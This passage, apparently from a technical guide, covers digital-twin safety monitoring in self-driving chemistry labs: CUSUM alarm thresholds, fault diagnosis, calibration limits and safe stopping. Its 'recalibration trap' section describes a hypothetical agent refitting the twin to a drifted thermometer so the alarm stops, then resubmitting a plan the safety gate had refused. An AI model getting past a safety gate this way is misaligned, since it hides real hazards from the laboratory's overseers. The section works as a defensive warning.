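| Steady offset | CUSUM, threshold 5 | CUSUM, threshold 8 | Single-reading limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 465 | about 9,600 | 370 |
| 0.25°C | 38 | 84 | 155 |
| 0.5°C | 10 | 16 | 44 |
| 1.0°C | 4 | 6 | 6 |

CUSUM detects small offsets much faster than a check on single readings does. This advantage disappears as the offset grows, and a single-reading check, like the one that aborts a run, is best for catching very large errors.

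With a threshold of 8, detecting the offset takes 16 readings on average, which is longer than the whole 12-minute addition. If the software reset the sum at the start of every run, it would usually miss the offset, so it should carry the sum from one run to the next. It should also keep separate sums for different operations, because hours of idle readings would otherwise dilute an error that appears only while the pump is feeding.

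### False alarms on twenty channels

At one reading a minute, a false alarm every 465 readings means one every 7 hours and 45 minutes. If the laboratory monitors 20 such channels, it will have a false alarm every 465 / 20, or about 23, minutes on average, which is roughly one for every two 12-minute runs. Operators would soon learn to ignore the alarms, or the laboratory would spend much of its time stopped.

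Raising the threshold to 8 increases the interval between false alarms across the 20 channels to about 8 hours. A threshold of 10 would increase it to about two and a half days, and detecting the half-degree offset would take an average of 20 readings. This is a good trade because the interval grows roughly exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. The right threshold depends on how much harm a half-degree error could do in the extra minutes before it is detected.

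These intervals are averages, and the actual time between false alarms varies widely. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* notes that, for limits on single readings, the standard deviation of the interval is about as large as its average. CUSUM behaves similarly, so two false alarms in one morning don't prove that the threshold is wrong.

Another option is to replace the 20 separate tests with one CUSUM that combines all the residuals using their covariances. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, simulated a well-known test of this kind, set to give a false alarm every 200 readings. To detect a combined shift of one spread, it needed 9.9 readings on average with two variables and 27 with twenty. Their own test assumes the direction of the shift, meaning how much each variable should move relative to the others. When the shift matched that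 direction, the test needed about 7 readings with two variables, and its formula gives the same delay for any number of variables.

A digital twin could help a laboratory test for a specific fault. For instance, the laboratory could simulate weaker cooling and record how each residual (the difference between a sensor reading and its predicted value) changes. A test built for that pattern would detect weak cooling sooner than a general test, but it could miss a fault that produces a different pattern.

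### Siegmund's approximation and correlated residuals

The CUSUM figures above come mostly from an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. For a sum that looks for offsets in one direction, the average number of readings before an alarm is:

N = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

Δ is the offset minus the allowance, and b is the threshold plus 1.166, all measured in spreads. The sum moves in jumps and so overshoots its boundaries, and the 1.166 corrects for this. If the offset equals the allowance, Δ is zero and the formula reduces to N = b².

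With no offset, Δ is −0.5. For threshold 5, b is 6.166 and N is 938. Using two sums, one for high readings and one for low, doubles the false alarm rate to about one every 469 readings. A more exact calculation gives 465. With the half-degree offset, Δ is +0.5 and N is 10.3. For threshold 8, the same steps give 9,556 readings between false alarms and a delay of 16.3 readings.

Chen and colleagues checked the approximate formula against simulations of their test. For a shift of half a spread, the formula gave 21.72 readings and the simulation gave 21.67. For a full spread, the results were 7.34 and 7.31. The formula is therefore accurate enough for choosing a threshold if its assumptions hold.

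The assumption most likely to fail is that the residuals are independent. A draught from an open door may cool the vessel for several minutes, and a slightly wrong reaction rate will affect a whole stage of a run. One high residual then tends to follow another, and the sum climbs as if there were a lasting offset.

If each residual keeps half of the previous one and adds fresh noise, the total of many residuals has three times the variance it would have if they were independent. Using that larger variance in Siegmund's formula gives a rough estimate of one false alarm every 20 readings at threshold 5, compared with one every 465 for independent residuals. With 20 channels, that would be about one false alarm a minute.

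A wrong value for the spread also changes how often false alarms occur. If the true spread is 0.6°C and the software uses 0.5°C, the interval between false alarms at threshold 5 falls from 465 readings to about 115.

The filter's residuals are less correlated than those from the whole-run prediction, but only if the filter's model is good. Taking readings further apart also reduces the correlation, but it lengthens the delay. The most convincing check is to run the test on old data from periods when people are confident nothing was wrong. With threshold 8 and 20 channels, a week of readings should produce about 21 false alarms. If it produces 200, the laboratory should set the threshold from its own data rather than trust the formula.

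### Live comparison at Berkeley Lab

Berkeley Lab's Digital Twin for Chemical Science compares predictions with measurements while an experiment is running. It models an X-ray instrument at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays for research. The instrument identifies the chemicals forming on a surface, such as that of a working battery, from their spectra. Scientists usually interpret these spectra after the experiment is over, and this can take weeks or months.

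In the "forward loop", the twin simulates how the chemicals on the surface will change, predicts their spectra, and compares these with the measured spectra. In the "inverse loop", it starts from the measured spectra and calculates which reactions, and at what speeds, could have produced them. Researchers can then decide what to measure next while the sample is still in the instrument. According to NERSC's *Science on the Double*, the lab's supercomputing centre hosts the software and links simulation results with data from the instrument.

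The team tested the twin on silver in contact with water, a system that chemists understand fairly well. Berkeley Lab reports that the predictions matched established experiments and theory. It also reports that the twin could predict within minutes how, when and where chemicals containing oxygen would appear on the silver. The announcement doesn't include the size of the remaining differences, so it is hard to judge how small an error the comparison could detect.

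The silver test shows that a detailed chemical comparison can be fast enough to influence an experiment in progress. But the twin is meant to help people interpret measurements, and the test didn't involve stopping an unsafe action or finding a failing sensor. The inverse loop could make a failing sensor harder to find. If the instrument's energy scale drifted, the software might fit the altered spectra with slightly different reactions, and the residuals would stay small. To use such a twin as a safety check, a laboratory would also need to save the forward prediction from before each fit and compare the new spectra with it.

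## Finding out whether the model, a sensor or the equipment is at fault

An alarm shows that the twin's predictions don't match the sensor readings, but not which is wrong. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) points out that engineers use the same comparison for two opposite purposes. They treat a mismatch as evidence of an error in the model when validating it, and as evidence of a fault in the machine when doing fault detection. A laboratory that relies on a twin for safety can't assume either explanation in advance, because the remedy for one problem can make the other worse.

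*Safe-SDL* attributes lasting divergence to "either model inadequacy or sensor degradation". This leaves out two common causes. The equipment or materials may have changed, as when deposits build up in a cooling jacket, or the hardware may not have carried out a command correctly, as when a pump slips. In both cases the sensors may be accurate, and the model may have been right until then.

### Four causes and the patterns they leave

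A single odd result is rarely enough to identify its cause. In one campaign run by *La Agente Óptima*, the first experiment returned a yield of exactly zero, although the analysis had passed its check. Either the reaction had made no product, or the software had failed to find a clear enough peak in the expected part of the spectrum. A run of zeros would suggest an instrument fault, since several recipes in a row are unlikely to all make no product.

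Four questions narrow the search. Does the error appear in one sensor or several? Does it affect one operation or all of them? Did it start suddenly? Does it occur when the equipment is at rest, or only under load, such as when a reaction gives off heat? The table lists the usual answers.

| Cause | Sensors | Operations | Onset | Rest or load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | Often several | Those that depend on the wrong part of the model | There from the first run, or from the first run under new conditions | Mostly under load |
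| Sensor degradation | Usually one | All that use the sensor | Slow for drift, sudden for damage | Both, if the offset is constant |
| Changed equipment or material | Often several | All that use the part or the batch | Slow for deposits and ageing, sudden for a blockage or a new bottle | Mostly under load |
| Action not carried out as commanded | Those that measure the result | One step, or every step by one device | Usually sudden, and may come and go | Only after the command |

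Each of these tendencies has exceptions. Several sensors can fail together if they share a power supply. A change in room conditions can look like a fault in many instruments at once, and *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* lists ambient variation, instrument drift and reagent ageing as things that can quickly make an agent's learned behaviour unreliable.

A controller can also make a fault show up in a different measurement. If a reactor's thermometer reads 4°C low and the controller adjusts the jacket temperature to hold the reading at 33°C, the contents will be at 37°C. The only visible sign is that the jacket is warmer than expected. Saad Saoud (2026) notes in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* that heating and ventilation controls can mask faults in the same way.

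Software can use such patterns to distinguish between causes, at least in a simulation. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) describes a simulation of four oil wells with 15 instruments, in which a program had to decide whether a deviation came from a faulty instrument, the weather or an attacker falsifying data. Faults usually affected one sensor. Weather affected two to eight sensors, whose deviations followed changes in heat or dust, and most attacks altered several sensors on the same network gateway.

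The program scored 0.82 out of a possible 1 on a measure that averages its performance over all the causes and normal operation. Without a twin to compare the readings with, it scored 0.58. It recognised every period with a stuck sensor but only 48% of those with a drifting one, partly because the simulated attackers sometimes produced the same slow ramp. It named the right cause for 42% of attacks when the alarm went off and for 73% six hours later. Waiting those six hours and sending unclear cases to a person gave the lowest average cost. However, the calculation left out the cost of waiting, which could be the largest cost in a laboratory with a warming reactor.

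Aljumaily and colleagues built these patterns into the simulator, so the results show only that software can recover them. Real faults may not leave the same patterns. When the team moved the program unchanged to a new simulated site, its score fell to 0.15. Refitting only the twin, on 60 periods of normal operation, brought it back to 0.83. This result probably carries over to laboratories, so a laboratory needs records of its own equipment working properly before it can diagnose a fault.

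### A second sensor or a reference standard

*LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (2026) concludes from earlier work on industrial measurements that any correction to a sensor's readings needs independent evidence. The simplest way to check a thermometer is with another thermometer. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong. A third can show which, unless two of them share a fault, such as a bad calibration. A reference standard, such as melting ice, a known weight or a solution of known colour, is better because its value doesn't depend on another sensor.

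In the invented reactor, suppose the agent runs the 30-minute addition. The reaction releases heat at 66.7 watts, and the twin predicts that the contents will settle at 33.3°C. The thermometer settles at 35.3°C, which is 2°C too high. At a plateau, the jacket removes heat as fast as the reaction releases it, so:

temperature above the jacket = q / UA

Three different faults would give the same reading:

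- The thermometer reads 2°C high, and the contents are at 33.3°C.
- The cooling has weakened by 13%, from 5 to 4.35 watts per degree, so the contents are 66.7 / 4.35 = 15.3°C above the jacket.
- The reaction releases 15% more heat, so the contents are 76.7 / 5 = 15.3°C above the jacket.

More readings on the plateau won't show whether the cause is a biased thermometer, weak cooling or extra heat. One reading before dosing would have helped. Once the contents have reached the temperature of a 20°C jacket, an accurate thermometer reads 20°C and one with a constant 2°C bias reads 22°C. Weak cooling and extra heat don't affect this reading, because there is no heat to remove yet.

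The check has to use something other than the suspect thermometer. If the twin takes its starting temperature from that thermometer, its prediction will start at 22°C and the residual will be zero. During the run, the predicted temperature loses the false 2°C, and the residual grows along the same curve as it would with 15% more heat. The reading at rest also can't show whether the contents' thermometer or the jacket's is wrong. If the jacket is really at 22°C, the contents will be too, and the jacket's thermometer is the one that is wrong.

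Some sensor errors don't appear when the equipment is at rest. A thermometer that is correct at 20°C but shows any rise above that as 15% larger than it is would also read 35.3°C on the plateau. Finding that error requires checking the thermometer at a higher temperature, such as in a warm bath alongside a trusted thermometer.

### Mass and heat balances

Chemical plants can check their sensors without adding more of them, because whatever flows into a vessel has to flow out or accumulate, and the same is true of heat. Tamhane and Mah (1985) note in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks* that measured flows usually don't satisfy these balances, because every measurement contains random error and some contain gross errors, which are too large to be noise.

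Data reconciliation finds the smallest adjustments that make the measurements balance. If y is a measured value, x its adjusted value and σ its typical error, the software minimises

sum of ((x − y) / σ)²

over all the sensors, on condition that the adjusted values satisfy the balances. Less accurate sensors get larger adjustments.

Suppose two pumps feed a mixing chamber that stays full. The flow meters read 10.0 and 5.0 millilitres a minute going in and 15.9 coming out, with typical errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The measured outflow exceeds the inflow by 0.9. Noise would typically produce an imbalance of about √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.24, so this one is almost four times as large as expected. This kind of test is called gross error detection.

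If the software skipped the test and reconciled the flows anyway, it would report 10.15, 5.15 and 15.30. These values balance, but if the outlet meter was faulty, the software has changed two correct readings to fit a wrong one. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) warns about this kind of bias and lists modelling errors, drifting measurements and equipment failures as possible sources. The balance alone can't identify the source, because leaving out any one of the three meters makes the other two consistent. A leak can't be the cause here, since it would make the outflow too low. Weighing the supply bottles would show whether the inflow is 15.0.

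A heat balance can help show whether the reaction in the reactor is giving off more heat than expected. On the plateau, the jacket water carries away all the heat the reaction releases. That is 66.7 watts if the thermometer is biased or the cooling is weak, and 76.7 watts if the reaction gives off more heat. At a water flow of 20 grams a second, the water would warm by 0.80°C in the first two cases and by 0.92°C in the third. To detect that 0.12°C difference, the laboratory would need very good thermometers on the jacket's inlet and outlet, and even a small heat loss to the room could make the comparison unreliable.

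### Running rival models side by side

Another method is to run several versions of the twin at once, each with a different fault built in, and see which one keeps matching the sensor readings. *Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Identification Using Multiple Model-based Hybrid Kalman Filter* (2015) applies this method to the sensors of gas turbine engines.

*A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* (2016) describes a related design, a bank of filters that each respond to every fault except one, which is different for each filter. When a fault occurs, the one filter that doesn't raise an alarm shows which fault it is. The paper's method can't handle a sensor fault and an actuator fault (in a pump, for example) at the same time.

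The three rival models of the reactor predict the same thermometer reading at the plateau, but different readings as the reactor approaches and leaves it. The table shows how many °C above the original prediction the thermometer would read under each model, assuming the twin's starting temperature is correct.

| Fault | Before dosing | 5 min into the addition | 10 min into it | At the end (30 min) | 5 min after | 10 min after |
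|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer 2°C high | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cooling down 13% | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Heat up 15% | 0 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Extra heat raises the temperature from the first minute. Weak cooling matters little until the contents are much hotter than the jacket, so its effect appears later and lasts longer.

The software can calculate the odds of each fault. For each model, it divides the difference between the reading and the model's prediction by the thermometer's typical error, 0.4°C, to get z. The model's support is proportional to e^(−z²/2). Suppose the reading 5 minutes into the addition is 0.5°C above the original prediction. If the three faults were equally likely beforehand, weak cooling is now about five times as likely as extra heat and about a thousand times as likely as a biased thermometer.

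Those odds apply only to the three faults on the list. If unreacted reagent builds up early and reacts later, the temperature will also rise late and fall slowly, and the model bank will probably indicate weak cooling. So the software should also check whether the best model fits well in absolute terms. If all the models fit badly, the cause is something not on the list.

### Planned tests

Two faults may look the same throughout ordinary operation. In active fault diagnosis, the laboratory tries to tell them apart by choosing an action for which the models of the two faults predict clearly different results. *Active Fault Diagnosis for a Class of Nonlinear Uncertain Systems* (2021) notes that wrong assumptions about uncertainty can lead to a poor choice of test.

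Some actions can reveal a fault much faster than others. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) tries 196 constant inputs on the same system with the same fault. Some reveal the fault in one step, while others need at least 42.

A good test for the reactor is to stop the feed and watch the contents cool. The temperature difference between the contents and the jacket falls to 37% of its starting value in one time constant, which is the heat capacity C divided by UA, the cooling power per degree of difference. This time doesn't depend on how much heat the reaction released beforehand. It is 1,600 / 5 = 320 seconds with normal cooling and 1,600 / 4.35 = 368 seconds with cooling of 4.35 watts per degree. The gap between the two cooling curves is largest about 6 minutes after dosing ends, when it reaches almost 0.8°C. That is only twice the thermometer's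 typical error, so the test needs a series of readings.

Leftover reagent would spoil this test because the heat it keeps releasing makes cooling look slower. To avoid this, the laboratory can fill the vessel with an inert liquid of the same heat capacity and warm it with a 50-watt electric heater. The liquid should settle 10°C above the jacket temperature if cooling is normal and 11.5°C above it if cooling has weakened. This test occupies the reactor for longer, but the heat input is known.

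Even a clear result may leave more than one possible cause. If the reaction is releasing 15% more heat than the twin predicts, the pump may have delivered 15% more reagent than commanded, the new batch of reagent may be more concentrated, or the twin's figure for the heat of reaction may be too low. Weighing the supply bottle before and after a run would test the first explanation, and running the reaction with the old batch would test the second. Checking old runs would test the third, because a wrong constant should have caused the same error in them.

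Some systems automate part of this work. In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Copilot for Quantum Sensor* (2025), AI agents run a cold-atom sensor. When they see a large deviation, they repeat each part of the experiment with the same settings, compare the results with those from normal operation to find the part that has changed, and then look up possible causes. The paper shows faults in the cooling light, the voltage for a magnetic field and a reference frequency. This method works well when a good earlier result exists, but it can't find an error that has been there since the first run.

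Every test is also an action, so it has to pass the gate. When the twin may be wrong, the gate needs wider margins or a person's approval. This is another reason to test with a 50-watt heater rather than a second dose of reagent.

### Why data alone can't separate a wrong parameter from a wrong model

The methods so far assume that each rival model has the right equations. If the equations themselves may be wrong, even unlimited data may not be enough. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, included this possibility in calibration. In simplified form, they wrote each measurement as

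measured value = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here x stands for the conditions of the run, such as the feed rate, and θ for the unknown parameters, such as the reactor's cooling figure. The new term, δ, is the model discrepancy, the error that remains even with the best parameters. Kennedy and O'Hagan treated δ as an unknown smooth curve and estimated it together with θ. They tried the method on measurements from a release of radiation at Tomsk, in Russia.

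For any value of the cooling figure θ, however wrong, some discrepancy δ makes the model's output plus δ fit the data exactly. The data therefore determine the sum, but not how much of it comes from the model and how much from δ.

*Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) demonstrated this with a simple machine. In the model, the work done equals a constant times the effort put in. The true constant is 0.65, but the model leaves out friction, which wastes some of the effort. *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) reports fits of the model to measurements at moderate and high effort. The estimated constant was 0.533 with 11 measurements (standard error 0.023) and 0.528 with 91 (standard error 0.007). The extra data made the estimate more precise but did not bring it closer to 0.65.

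Adding a discrepancy term improved predictions but didn't recover the constant. The estimate still missed 0.65, although its wider uncertainty better reflected what was known. Predictions within the range of the data were good and improved with more measurements, but more measurements didn't help outside that range. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true constant only after they added realistic knowledge about the discrepancy, in this case that the machine's losses are zero at zero effort and grow from there.

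Statisticians have since found other ways to determine the parameters, but these also depend on outside knowledge. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, split the discrepancy into several parts and fix its average over chosen ranges of conditions in advance, at zero if nothing better is known. They prove that, under these and a few other constraints, the data determine the parameters. Their method was also much more accurate than existing calibration methods at predicting how mirrors for chip-making machines behave at temperatures far above those in the data. But if the assumed average is wrong, the error may end up in the physical parameters.

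The reactor's twin ignores heat exchanged with the room, so it could have this problem. Suppose the vessel also loses 0.5 watts to the room for each degree it is warmer than the room. With the jacket and the room both at 20°C, a fit to the data would give a cooling figure of 5.5 instead of 5, and every prediction would be right. If the agent then sets the jacket to 5°C, the room will warm the vessel and the contents will settle at 6.4°C, while the twin predicts 5°C. The thermometer will seem to read 1.4°C high to anyone who trusts the equations.

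A laboratory can still use a model with physically incorrect parameters if it stays within the conditions where it validated the model's predictions. This is harder in a self-driving laboratory, because the agent's job is to try new conditions.

### The recalibration trap

When a twin's predictions differ from a sensor's readings, the easiest response is to adjust the twin until they match. *Data-Driven Supervision of a Thermal-Hydraulic Process Towards a Physics-Based Digital Twin* (2026) describes a monitoring method that treats any difference between model and measurement, beyond noise and approximation error, as a sign that a component's parameters have changed. This inference is correct only if the sensors are accurate and the model's equations are complete.

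Suppose the reactor's cooling and heat release are normal, but the thermometer has drifted and reads 4°C low. During the 30-minute addition the contents settle at 33.3°C and the thermometer reads 29.3°C. An agent that trusts the reading and fits only the plateau will conclude that the jacket is cooling better than expected:

UA = 66.7 / 9.33 = 7.14 watts per degree

The twin now matches the thermometer, so the residual goes to zero and the alarm stops. The agent then resubmits the 10-minute plan that the gate had refused.

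| | Before recalibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling figure | 5 W per degree | 7.14 W per degree |
| Worst-case cooling (20% weaker) | 4 W per degree | 5.71 W per degree |
| Worst-case peak of the 10-minute plan | 62.7°C | 54.0°C |
| Decision with a 60°C limit | Refuse | Allow |

The reactor itself has not changed. If the cooling really is 20% weaker than 5 watts per degree and the heat 10% greater, the contents will still reach 62.7°C. The thermometer will read 58.7°C then, so the record will show a run that stayed under its limit. An interlock with its own sensor could still stop the pump, but no safeguard that relies on the main thermometer would.

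The original error also looked harmless, because a reactor that runs cooler than predicted doesn't seem to need urgent attention. An agent trying to speed up experiments has a reason to accept the lower temperature as real. Even if no one decides to recalibrate, a Kalman filter that continuously estimates the cooling figure could make the same change gradually, with residuals too small to set off the alarm tests.

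Two of the checks described above would catch this error before the next run. First, with a 20°C jacket, the thermometer would read 16°C at rest, and nothing in the reactor is cold enough to explain that. Second, fitting the whole run rather than only its plateau would show the contents cooling after dosing with a time constant of 320 seconds, whereas a cooling figure of 7.14 implies 224 seconds. The 10-minute plan would also reveal the error, but only while it was running. Even if the cooling and the heat were both normal, the thermometer would peak at 49.9°C instead of the predicted 46.1°C. The gate had allowed for an error of that size, so the software wouldn't stop the run.

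Sensor drift doesn't always do this much damage. Saad Saoud simulated a building in which a controller increases the ventilation when carbon dioxide passes a threshold. The controller's decisions differed from those of one that knew the true level 2.6% of the time with normal drift, and 7.0% of the time with eight times the drift. Air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed in either case. This may be because most of the wrong decisions came when the level was near the threshold and either choice was acceptable. The building's controller also makes a new decision every 15 minutes, while a gate that approves a fast dose of reagent may be unable to correct a mistake. Saad Saoud notes that a small error near a threshold can have disproportionate consequences.

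### Two diagnoses with VERID

Delley and colleagues describe two faults in enough detail to show what an AI agent can find and where it still needed a person. In both cases, the agent ran on a preview version of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The first was the eleven-step dye dilution, in which each step diluted three of the four dyes only about 1.4- to 1.5-fold instead of 2-fold. These errors multiply, so eleven steps that should dilute a dye about 2,000-fold dilute it only about 50-fold if each step is 1.43-fold. Wells that should have matched also differed widely.

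The agent noticed both problems in the plate reader's data and suggested that the robot wasn't mixing the wells enough, which was reasonable but incomplete. A human operator then watched side-view video of the plate and found two causes. The robot was dispensing, mixing and drawing liquid at the very bottom of the wells, where the dense dye had settled. Because the pipette's channels sit at slightly different heights, some tips also pressed flat against the bottom and were partly blocked. In the video, some wells received no visible dye until the tip lifted.

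The settling dye was a model error, because VERID doesn't simulate it. The blocked tips prevented an action from being carried out as commanded. The agent fixed both by keeping the tips 1.5 millimetres above the bottom and mixing from the bottom of the liquid to the top. The dilution factors came close to 2, and the differences between matching wells almost disappeared. Since the agent made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

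In the second case, the agent itself found the cause, and the operator decided which limitations to accept and which to try to overcome. After a dilution run, channel 8 of the pipette read far below the other channels, as if it were drawing too little liquid. Neighbouring dilution levels also disagreed by 15% to 20%.

The agent stopped the protocol and designed a set of tests across eight columns of a plate:

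1. With dry tips on all eight channels, the absorbance (a measure of how much light the dye blocks) was 1.58 and varied by only 1.4%. Channel 8 was therefore drawing the right amount.
2. The agent then repeated what the robot had done in the original run, when only seven tips fitted into the trough. Channels 1 to 7 mixed the concentrated dye first, and channel 8 stayed dry. Channel 8 again read about 28% below the others.
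3. Finally, the agent reversed the arrangement, so that channels 2 to 8 mixed the dye and channel 1 stayed dry. Channel 8 now read 2.20, like its neighbours, and channel 1 read 1.58, or 29% too low.

The low reading moved with the dry tip, so the cause couldn't be channel 8. The other seven channels were delivering too much dye. Mixing had coated the inside of their tips with concentrated dye, which later washed into the wells and added 4.9 microlitres, or about 41%, to an intended dose of 12. The same film explains most of the disagreement between dilution levels. A well meant to get 24 microlitres got 28.9 and one meant to get 12 got 16.9, so the first had 1.71 times as much dye as the second instead of twice as much.

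Delley and colleagues emphasize that repeating the runs could not have fixed either fault, because both errors came back every time. The two cases illustrate what the system can do but don't establish a success rate. The second also shows how the agent could have fallen into the recalibration trap. If it had adjusted channel 8 to dispense 41% more, all eight channels would have agreed but been wrong.

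## Pausing, restricting and resuming operations

Finding out why a twin and its sensors disagree can take hours, and the laboratory has to decide what may run in the meantime. Stopping everything wastes a lot of work if the cause is a slightly worn sensor, and some equipment is more dangerous stopped than running. *Safe-SDL* allows for restricting operations until someone resolves the disagreement, which leaves the laboratory to choose what to restrict and when.

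### Six responses and their triggers

The right response depends on how large the error is, how long it has lasted and how much harm the operation could do. In the invented reactor, an error of half a degree needs no response until there are more readings. A reading of 49°C six minutes into the 12-minute addition needs an immediate response, because the error is outside the range the gate allowed for. An error of 2°C matters less during the 30-minute addition, when the contents stay near 33°C, than during an addition that could reach 58°C.

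| Response | Typical trigger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Log the error and keep watching | One odd reading, far from any limit | The thermometer reads 1.5°C high once while the reactor is idle |
| Widen the margins | A small, lasting error whose size and pattern are known | A pump delivers 2% too much in every run |
| Allow only some operations | A lasting error with no known cause | The reactor settles 2°C above the prediction |
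| Require a person's approval | An unexplained error in a hazardous operation, or one that returns after a repair | The 2°C error comes back a day after cleaning the jacket |
| Stop after the current step | A mismatch that affects the next step but not the current one | The next plate isn't where the twin has it |
| Go to the safe state at once | A reading outside the approved range, the loss of a critical sensor, or danger to a person | The contents reach 49°C after six minutes |

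Each response needs a deadline, or monitoring can go on for weeks. For example, if nobody has explained a 2°C error in the reactor temperature after a day, every addition to the reactor could require a person's approval. The response should also cover only the equipment that the error affects. An unexplained reactor temperature is no reason to stop a plate reader, unless the reactor and plate reader share something such as a power supply.

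A twin needs separate triggers for lost data, because a missing reading has no residual. While the reactor is idle, its Kalman filter can go without readings for ten minutes, because its typical error grows only to about 0.75°C. But at the start of the 12-minute addition, the contents warm by about 6°C a minute, so ten seconds without a reading can hide a degree of warming. The software should therefore stop the feed after a few seconds without a reading. It should also stop the feed if the thermometer shows exactly the same value for a minute during dosing, because the sensor has probably stopped working. After a network failure, a robot arm needs a new camera image before it moves, because someone may have rearranged the bench.

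### When stopping does harm

The reactor is in its safe state when the feed is off and the cooling and stirring are on. Cutting all the power would also stop the feed, but any reagent still in the vessel would keep reacting without cooling. Stopping the stirrer is risky too, because the reagent can collect in a layer that mixes in all at once when the stirrer restarts.

Living cells need warmth and fresh nutrients even when a run is paused. The laboratory-automation company Automata (2026) warns that an error in an overnight cell-culture run could ruin the experiment and set a laboratory back by months. Scientific American reported that the robots at Berkeley's A-Lab halt until a student logs in. The samples there are mostly powders, which can usually wait until morning.

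A robot arm may be holding an open flask when it is stopped. Some grippers need power to stay closed, so cutting the power makes them drop the flask. Even if the grip holds, the flask will keep heating if the arm stops above a hotplate.

A laboratory has to define a safe state for each stage of an operation and specify how long that state stays safe. A cooled reactor can probably wait for hours once its reagent has reacted. Cells in an incubator can wait until their nutrients run low, but an open flask of volatile solvent can perhaps wait only a few minutes.

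The gate can check in advance whether a plan can be stopped safely by simulating both the plan and an emergency stop at many points in it. If reagent builds up, a plan that stays within its limits when everything works may still have a period when no stop is safe. The gate should refuse such a plan, or at least send it to a person. The hardware also needs a sensible response to a power cut. For the reactor, springs could close the feed valve and open the cooling-water valve while a battery keeps the stirrer turning.

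### Stop categories for machines

Engineers who design industrial machines have long had to decide whether a stop should cut the power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors immediately, and the machine coasts or brakes to a halt.
- Category 1 uses the power to bring the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts it.
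- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, uses the same categories. Its 2025 edition includes monitored standstill, in which the robot stays powered while a safety function checks that it isn't moving.

For an arm holding an open flask, a category 2 stop with monitored standstill is usually best, because the arm can keep its grip and put the flask down later. If the arm might crush someone's hand, a category 0 or 1 stop is right, whatever happens to the flask.

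The stop categories deal with the movement of machines, so applying them to chemistry takes some care. A category 0 stop for the whole reactor would switch off the stirrer and the cooling pump along with the feed. It would be better to connect the feed pump to the emergency circuit but not the cooling pump. The stirrer should have its own stop button, in case it catches someone's sleeve.

### People, fires and other dangers outside the twin

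Most laboratory twins don't model people or fires, so a run can match its prediction while someone lies unconscious beside the robot. Other sensors have to trigger the response to such emergencies. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the University of Liverpool that combines colour, depth and infrared cameras with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The system monitors a laboratory where three mobile robots work and can stop or redirect them.

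It treats a fire as most urgent, then a possible medical emergency, then a missing lab coat:

- If an infrared camera measures more than a set temperature (55°C in the tests), the system asks a model where on the laboratory map the robots would be out of the way, sends them there and alerts staff. The robots carry lithium batteries, which could make a fire worse.
- If someone is no longer upright, it alerts other staff and moves the robots to leave a clear path to that person.
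- If someone has no lab coat, it freezes the robots and plays spoken warnings. After ten minutes it sends a message to the staff.

Munguia-Galeano and colleagues report 88% success in spotting hazards and 95% in deciding where the robots should go. They used recordings of people kneeling and crawling and simulated the other hazards, because starting a fire or staging an emergency near moving robots would have been unsafe.

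In images with up to three people, some partly hidden, the better of the two main models recognised 97% of the people on the floor but raised a false alarm for 17% of those who weren't. It took 12 seconds per image, so at the same error rate a single camera watching one person would raise about 50 false alarms an hour. Everyday scenes are probably easier than these images, but a laboratory would still want several detections in a row before it moved the robots away. A conventional program took 9 milliseconds per image and raised few false alarms, but it missed 37% of the people on the floor.

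Twelve seconds is fast enough to call for help but too slow to prevent a collision. A robot moving at half a metre a second would travel 6 metres in that time, so it still needs its own laser scanner and a direct way to stop.

The 95% figure depends on help from ordinary software. In the fire tests, the models chose acceptable positions in 1 to 6 of every 10 trials when given the map alone or with a list of every position. They succeeded in 8 to 10 of every 10 when software had first removed the positions near people and hazards, which was the main safety decision. Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2025) concluded in the first version of *Chemist Eye* that these models could not yet be trusted with autonomous safety decisions but were promising for alerting people. The models were small enough to run on modest computers, and current models would probably choose better. But a fixed parking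 place for each hazard would be simpler and easier to test.

Reacting quickly enough to a fire is a harder problem. The infrared data arrive in about 0.3 seconds, but a solvent fire can spread within seconds, and Munguia-Galeano and colleagues think the robots would be unlikely to move away in time. Laboratories still need smoke detectors and sprinklers.

A camera system may miss fewer hazards if it has information about the experiment. In *A Multimodal Framework Integrating Procedural Texts and Visual Perception*, Xu and Zhao (2026) gave a video monitor the text of the laboratory procedure so that it could check for the hazards of each step. Its "missing rate" fell from 65% to about 34%. In a self-driving laboratory, the gate already has a record of the current step and could send it to the camera system. A missing rate of 34% is still far too high for a system that is the only protection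 against a hazard.

### Weighing the cost of a pause

For alarms that don't call for an immediate stop, a simple cost rule can help. Let p be the probability that there is a fault that will cause harm if work continues, C the cost of pausing and H the cost of the harm. Continuing costs p × H on average, so pausing is cheaper when

p > C / H

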